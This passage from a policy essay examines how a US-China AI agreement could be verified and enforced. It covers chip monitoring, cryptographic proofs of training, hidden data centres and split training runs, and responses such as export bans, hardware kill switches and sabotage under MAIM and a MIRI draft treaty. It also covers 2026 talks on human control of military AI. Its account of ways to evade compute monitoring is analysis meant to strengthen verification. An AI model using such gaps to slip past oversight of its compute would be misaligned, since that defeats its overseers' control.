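*zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles larger models by checking a single pass through the model instead of the whole training process. Its prototype worked on models with about 100 times as many parameters as the largest model handled by the earlier systems in its comparison, and it produced a certificate faster than some of those systems could prove one training step for a much smaller model. Its benchmarks used synthetic inputs. The reference agreement limits how much computing training can use, and a certificate of the outcome would not by itself show how much was used.

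A company could prove every detail of its declared training run while training another model on different chips. Cryptography can support the first two of Baker and colleagues' claims, but it doesn't replace the inventory and the accounting.

### What governments could use now

Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods they examined need years of research before they can be used. But they think governments could verify many agreements soon, because more access can often replace missing technology. An inspector who can enter a data centre, count its chips and watch its cables relies less on chips with built-in reporting. The table separates what people have already used or tested from what a US-China agreement would still need.

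| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, cameras, interviews and whistleblower programmes | Long use in other inspections or regulation | Permission to use them in the relevant data centres |
| Security features inside chips | Commercial products and a pilot with willing partners | Confidence that a state could not defeat them |
| Random checks of stored weights | A detailed proposal from 2023 | Suitable logging software, and reliable tests for false transcripts |
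| Hashes of data-centre traffic | A design and a software simulation | A working device and a secure facility for later checks |
| Compute accounting from power readings | Measurements on individual chips | Known error and false alarm rates at full scale |
| Cryptographic proofs of training | Proofs for limited fine-tuning and for some training outcomes | An affordable proof of a complete leading-edge run |

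Combining methods can help before any one of them is complete. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that a monitor who only measures power draw and checks the declared number format is left with wide uncertainty. If the monitor also repeats the declared work on its own hardware, it can measure how much energy that work should take and reduce the uncertainty. The researchers repeated their measurements on three more chips of the same model, but did not test a data centre with 60,000 chips.

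Some proposals would add a secure processor beside each AI chip to check its work privately. Ammann, who helped design one of these systems, considers it technically feasible. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Similar processors could also block prohibited work, but that would make them a means of enforcement as well as verification.

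### What chip monitoring can miss

A cheating state would choose whichever route was least likely to expose it, so Baker and colleagues judge a verification system by its weakest part. Suppose monitors had a 95 percent chance of catching a violation in a declared data centre but only a 30 percent chance of finding an undeclared one. A cheating state would use an undeclared centre. In the first section's example, with a penalty of 2.5, the 30 percent chance of being caught would reduce the payoff from cheating only from 5 to 4.25. That is still more than the 4 from mutual restraint, so the two states would remain in a prisoner's dilemma.

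Koopmanschap and Barten think verification is likely to be weakest at finding hidden chips. They report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, about 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. Many of the rest probably belong to smaller companies with nothing to hide, and governments have better sources than a research group does. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. Smaller facilities are harder to find, and most of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding unknown ones.

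If the United States and China tracked every new chip from the factory, they would mainly have to find the chips sold before the agreement began, which would matter less as faster ones replaced them. But tracking would require cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands and other countries in the supply chain, as well as from any country that rented computing power to American or Chinese developers.

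Developers can also spread one run across several companies or countries. A threshold applied to each data centre separately would then miss the run's total size. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as a single stock and sampling from it, which is practical only for the largest runs.

Better algorithms would gradually make any fixed threshold obsolete. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, the two countries would have to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years to keep covering that capability, and carry out about eight times as many inspections. Baker and colleagues therefore don't expect verification to permanently prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading. It could give governments time to study the newest systems and prepare defences before others can build them cheaply.

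A model can also improve after its main training, through further training or longer reasoning, and Pachocki's proposed limit has the same gap. Daley still considers training a sensible place to start, because a very large run is visible and produces evidence before anyone uses the model. But he calls it a warning sign rather than a measure of capability, and thinks the parties to an agreement would have to change what they monitor over time.

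### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that technical progress could widen these gaps and make a deal harder, because secrecy, better analysis and political demands for proof can reinforce one another. He starts from the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Records that show whether a run stayed below a threshold may also reveal how quickly a country can assemble its chips, which data centres serve its military and how its best laboratory works.

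Better analysis makes those records more revealing. AI systems could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to infer a rival's plans. A government must also consider what a rival might learn from the same records in ten years with better software. The government may therefore share less information, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying.

Opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand stricter proof. Scientists can estimate how likely a monitor is to miss a violation, but politicians decide whether that chance is acceptable. In the test-ban talks, it really was possible to hide an explosion in a cavern, but opponents stressed the assumptions that made it look easiest. Stricter proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying and starts the cycle again.

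The first section's payoffs show how this could happen. With a penalty of 2.5, a false alarm rate of 0.1 and a 60 percent chance of catching a cheat, complying is worth 3.75 and cheating 3.5 before the burden of being monitored, so members have a reason to comply. If the monitoring exposes secrets worth 1, each member keeps 2.75, more than the 2 it would get from a race. If better analysis raised the chance of detection to 80 percent but doubled the value of the secrets exposed, cheating would become less attractive, but each member would keep only 1.75. That is less than it would get from a race, so neither would join despite the better detection.

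Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Each monitoring channel should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The splitter in Cankaya and colleagues' design is an attempt at this, since it lets the company see exactly what the inspector receives. Daley also wants limits on how long monitors keep data, and tests of what someone could learn by combining many harmless answers. He cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but admits nobody has shown that it would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. Such rules also could not restrain what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

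He would address exaggerated doubts about the monitoring system by testing it. A panel that both sides trusted would try to defeat the system under conditions agreed in advance. Independent teams would repeat the work, and the panel would publish its conclusions and the remaining uncertainty, but not instructions for cheating. A politician who claimed that the system was useless would then have to respond to the test results. This would not persuade people who opposed the agreement for other reasons, and it would fail if either country distrusted the panel.

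The missile scanner that Soviet and American negotiators agreed on suggests that the cycle can be broken. But they knew what they needed to measure, and the missile did not change from year to year. AI and the tools for analysing it are both improving quickly, so a compromise over access may not last long.

Daley therefore wants joint technical tests to begin before governments settle their negotiating positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear testing over two decades, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later used ideas from the group. For AI, Daley proposes short rounds of testing by government agencies, companies and independent scientists, starting with unofficial exercises if necessary. The testers could work without a treaty, using willing companies' data centres to measure how often each verification method raises a false alarm, how much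 it reveals and how quickly it gives warning.

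## Proposals for responding to a violation of an AI agreement

Monitoring can show that a rival has cheated, but it doesn't stop the rival or protect anyone else. In his 1961 article on arms control, *After Detection – What?*, the American strategist Fred Iklé asked what should happen once a violation is found. An early complier needs an answer before it signs, because a known violation that nobody acts on hurts it as much as a secret one. In the dispute over the INF Treaty, for example, the United States' only remaining remedy was to withdraw.

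Writers on AI agreements have proposed four main responses to a violation. The honest party could resume its own development, withdraw benefits such as chips or market access, rely on hardware that blocks prohibited work, or sabotage the violator's project, by force if necessary.

### How much a delay matters

The slower the response, the further a violator can get. METR tracks AI progress by estimating the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimated that this length doubles roughly every four months. In May, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time.

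Suppose two developers both stop at models that can handle 16-hour tasks, but one secretly continues. If the task length doubles every four months, its models could handle 32-hour tasks after four months and 64-hour tasks after eight. A response after one month would have limited the gain to about 19 percent. In January, METR estimated a shorter doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. At that rate, the length of task the violator's models could handle would grow more than sixfold in eight months.

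This is an extrapolation. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and a secret project might progress more slowly because it would have fewer chips and staff. Task length also doesn't measure strategic advantage. A model that handles tasks four times as long could give its owner a trivial or a decisive advantage.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some models had already passed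 in 2025, and require monitoring of runs above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored building.

These limits give the other parties time to respond. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A hidden group of 1,000 would reach that total in 12 days, but it would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶, the threshold used in the last section's examples. Better algorithms would shorten these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, which is one reason the draft also bans much AI research.

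A state accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the treaty's Executive Council then orders an inspection, the state has 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes.

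The deadlines are short, but the voting rule could make them ineffective. The Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and it decides by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own data centres or a finding against itself. The Iran deal's snapback avoided this problem by requiring a vote to stop the penalty. A similar rule would let an inspection go ahead unless both countries voted against it.

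The draft relies instead on each country's own judgement. Both countries would run their own verification programmes, with access to everything the treaty's technical staff collected. Any party with credible evidence could take Protective Actions without the Council's approval, and the Council would review them afterwards. This prevents a veto from protecting a violator, but it brings back Hobbes's problem that each side decides for itself whether its fears are justified.

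### Resuming development

An honest party can resume its work without anyone's permission. Gan's model of a pause, described in the first section, depends on this response. But it protects the leader much better than the follower. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China cheated for eight months before the United States restarted, and both worked at the same pace, the United States would be two months behind. If the United States cheated for eight months instead, China would be 14 months behind.

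A restart also takes time. Like the United States after the 1963 test ban, an AI developer would need to stay ready to resume by keeping its team together and its chips available. An agreement that bans research and disperses the researchers makes cheating harder, but it also slows the honest party's restart.

The MIRI draft nearly rules out resumption as a legal response. A party must give 12 months' notice before leaving and remove or disable its large groups of chips during that time. Scher and colleagues want these barriers because they fear that one withdrawal would lead to others. They also believe that superintelligence would threaten everyone regardless of who built it, so a second project would add to the danger. For governments that share this belief, a threat to restart would not be credible, as in Gan's grimmest example. Governments less worried about extinction may refuse to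 give up the option to restart.

A more limited right to restart might suit both. The honest party could train models up to the level the violator had reached, and no further. This would restore the balance without ending all restraint, but the parties would need to know how far the violator had got.

### Withdrawing chips and market access

The draft also reserves AI chips and chipmaking machines for members. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, this rewards states for joining and gives them something to lose if they cheat.

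A government can ban exports in a day, but the violator can keep using the chips it already owns. The 90-day run on 50,000 chips in the last section would finish on schedule even if all sales stopped on its first day. An embargo can slow the violator's later projects, but it does little to protect the honest party from the current one. The exporter also loses sales and risks retaliation. In September 2026 the United States was still pressing China about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals.

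The United States has already used much of this penalty against China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

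Threatening to withhold chips does little to deter a country that already can't buy them. The United States could offer such a country better chips for joining an agreement and stop supplying them after a violation. But the chips would strengthen a rival before any violation occurred, and the rival would keep those already delivered.

### Chips that block prohibited work

Parties could use hardware to prevent some violations instead of punishing them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building rules into the equipment around AI chips. A "guarantee processor" would check what a chip was doing, and a secure enclosure would protect the equipment from tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers a design that uses the network controller, through which a chip exchanges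 data with other chips. Large training runs depend on these connections, so a device that controlled them could block such a run.

Such a device would act immediately, without an accusation or a vote. The honest party would lose nothing, because the violator could not get ahead. A mistake would usually do limited harm. If the processor wrongly stopped a climate simulation, the owner could rerun it after asking inspectors to review it.

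Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's large groups of chips. Chips could also require regular licences from several countries. If a licence lasted 30 days, a violator's chips would stop working within 30 days after the other countries refused to renew it, even if the violator had expelled all inspectors. Or countries could keep their data centres in the territory of a third party, which could seize them.

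But a dishonest country could use a kill switch to shut down its rival's chips, keep its own running and race alone. A false alarm could destroy hardware worth billions of dollars and stop any hospital or bank that relied on it. Licences are less dangerous because the parties can renew them after discovering a mistake, but each country would still depend on its rivals' permission to run much of its economy.

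All these methods rely on chip security, which a state might defeat. Scher and colleagues add that owners can decline to install new tracking software. A country that makes its own chips could also leave out the guarantee processor, unless inspectors watched its factories. The method is therefore most promising for new chips from a supply chain that both sides can examine.

### Sabotage and force

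In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, using methods that could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

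*Against racing to AGI* prefers MAIM to a race because the threats would slow both sides down. But it warns that better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective. Deterrence would then depend on missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the threat of sabotage requires red lines that states can communicate and monitor, the ability to carry out the sabotage, and leaders willing to order it. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing models, but weak enough for rival states to see inside and interfere. The attacks might also have to continue for years. If each one set a project back two months and the attacker needed three months to prepare the next, the project would still gain a month every time.

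The comparison with nuclear weapons has its own critics. In the standoff modelled in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

Here π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage if it fails, and I is the loss from acting itself. If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize must be worth about 12 to justify a strike with a 90 percent chance of success, but 910 to justify one with a 10 percent chance. Submarines that can survive an attack keep the chance of success low, so each side can wait.

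The paper argues that a race to human-level AI has no equivalent of those submarines, so waiting offers no safety. If the leader keeps control of its system, it will dominate the follower completely, and if it loses control, the follower will share in the disaster.

A defender of MAIM can answer that rivals would act before the project succeeded and so would not need to retaliate afterwards. That is right, but they would have to discover the project in time, without the inspectors and declarations that a treaty would provide. They would also have to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial research, when almost every leading developer is trying to build more capable models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites other sceptics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025).

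The MIRI draft contains rules meant to limit the use of force. States should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. An attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured attack. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep this promise after another country has bombed its data centres, especially if the nuclear power had not violated the agreement.

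Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents. They say precedents show that a measure is feasible, not that it will work. Neither target had nuclear weapons. After the attacks on Iran, inspectors lost access to the bombed sites. Strikes on data centres could have the same effect, and they would not destroy a finished model that the violator had already copied elsewhere.

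### How much evidence each response needs

| Response | Speed | Cost to the punisher | Harm from a false alarm | Protection for the honest party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | Weeks or months, depending on readiness | A return to the race | A race that nobody wanted, though both sides can stop again | Good for a leader who acts early, poor for a follower |
| Withdrawing chips or market access | A day to impose, months or years to take effect | Lost trade and possible retaliation | Lost trade and trust | Little against a run already under way |
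| Hardware that blocks prohibited work | Immediate for built-in rules, up to the renewal date for licences | Low once installed | Small for an interrupted job, very large for a kill switch | Strong if the hardware is secure and covers every large group of chips |
| Sabotage or force | Hours to months | Possible war | Destruction that nobody can reverse, and possible war | Uncertain, because a copied model may survive |

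In the first section's example, mutual restraint is worth 4, a race 2, and restraint while the other side cheats 0. Suppose an honest party receives an alarm and believes it is true with probability q. Waiting is worth 4(1 − q). If the rival would also restart, restarting is worth 2 whether or not the alarm is true, so it is better than waiting once q exceeds 50 percent. Now suppose an attack is worth 3 if the rival is guilty and −20 if it is innocent. Attacking is better than restarting only if q exceeds about 96 percent. These payoffs are invented, but they show why an agreement should set different standards of proof for different responses.

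The responses also differ in how much they depend on consent. A right to resume development fits a voluntary agreement because each party keeps a freedom it had before joining. Built-in hardware rules are voluntary if both sides choose them and can examine the design, but not if an exporter secretly imposes them on its customers. Withdrawing benefits that the agreement created is also voluntary, but cutting off existing trade to make a state join is pressure.

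MAIM rests entirely on threats, since the target never agrees to anything. The MIRI draft combines threats with consent. Members consent to inspections, penalties and even attacks, but states that refuse to join lose access to AI chips and can be attacked if they try to build superintelligence, so the draft is coercive towards outsiders by the first section's test. Scher and colleagues would answer that nobody has a right to endanger the rest of the world by staying out, which may justify the coercion but doesn't make joining a free choice.

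### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In his September essay, Amodei described possible levels of international agreement, from bans on narrow dangerous uses to a full pause. The United States and China have so far reached something near the bottom of that range.

After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which China's foreign ministry confirmed, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* But the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what each side would disclose (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα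 συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thinks the US and China would be likely to use their planned AI incident channel if an AI agent from one country broke into websites in the other. He says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. A working channel could keep a false alarm from turning into a conflict by letting a government quickly explain that an apparent attack was an accident. But each side would be reporting on itself, and the other would have to decide whether to believe it.

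In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions". Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

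No written statement from the talks included the agreement on human control, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained what makes a military action "major". An outside observer would struggle to tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. Both armed forces also have a reason to reduce the human role. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation, told VOA that China's military has tried to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. In September the American defence secretary announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

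The published accounts of the Washington and Shenzhen talks mention no inspections or response to a violation. They also don't report a formal session of the dialogue in November. Neither agreement limits how fast a country may develop AI, and Bessent said in the same interview that the United States "must stay ahead". So a government that slowed down now would have no assurance from these talks that its rival would too.

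The staged plan that accompanies the MIRI draft puts a declaration by heads of state and secure communication channels before tests of verification, and binding limits after those tests. The September and November agreements resemble parts of the early stages. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the United States and China will go much further soon. He thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most their relationship can bear, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.
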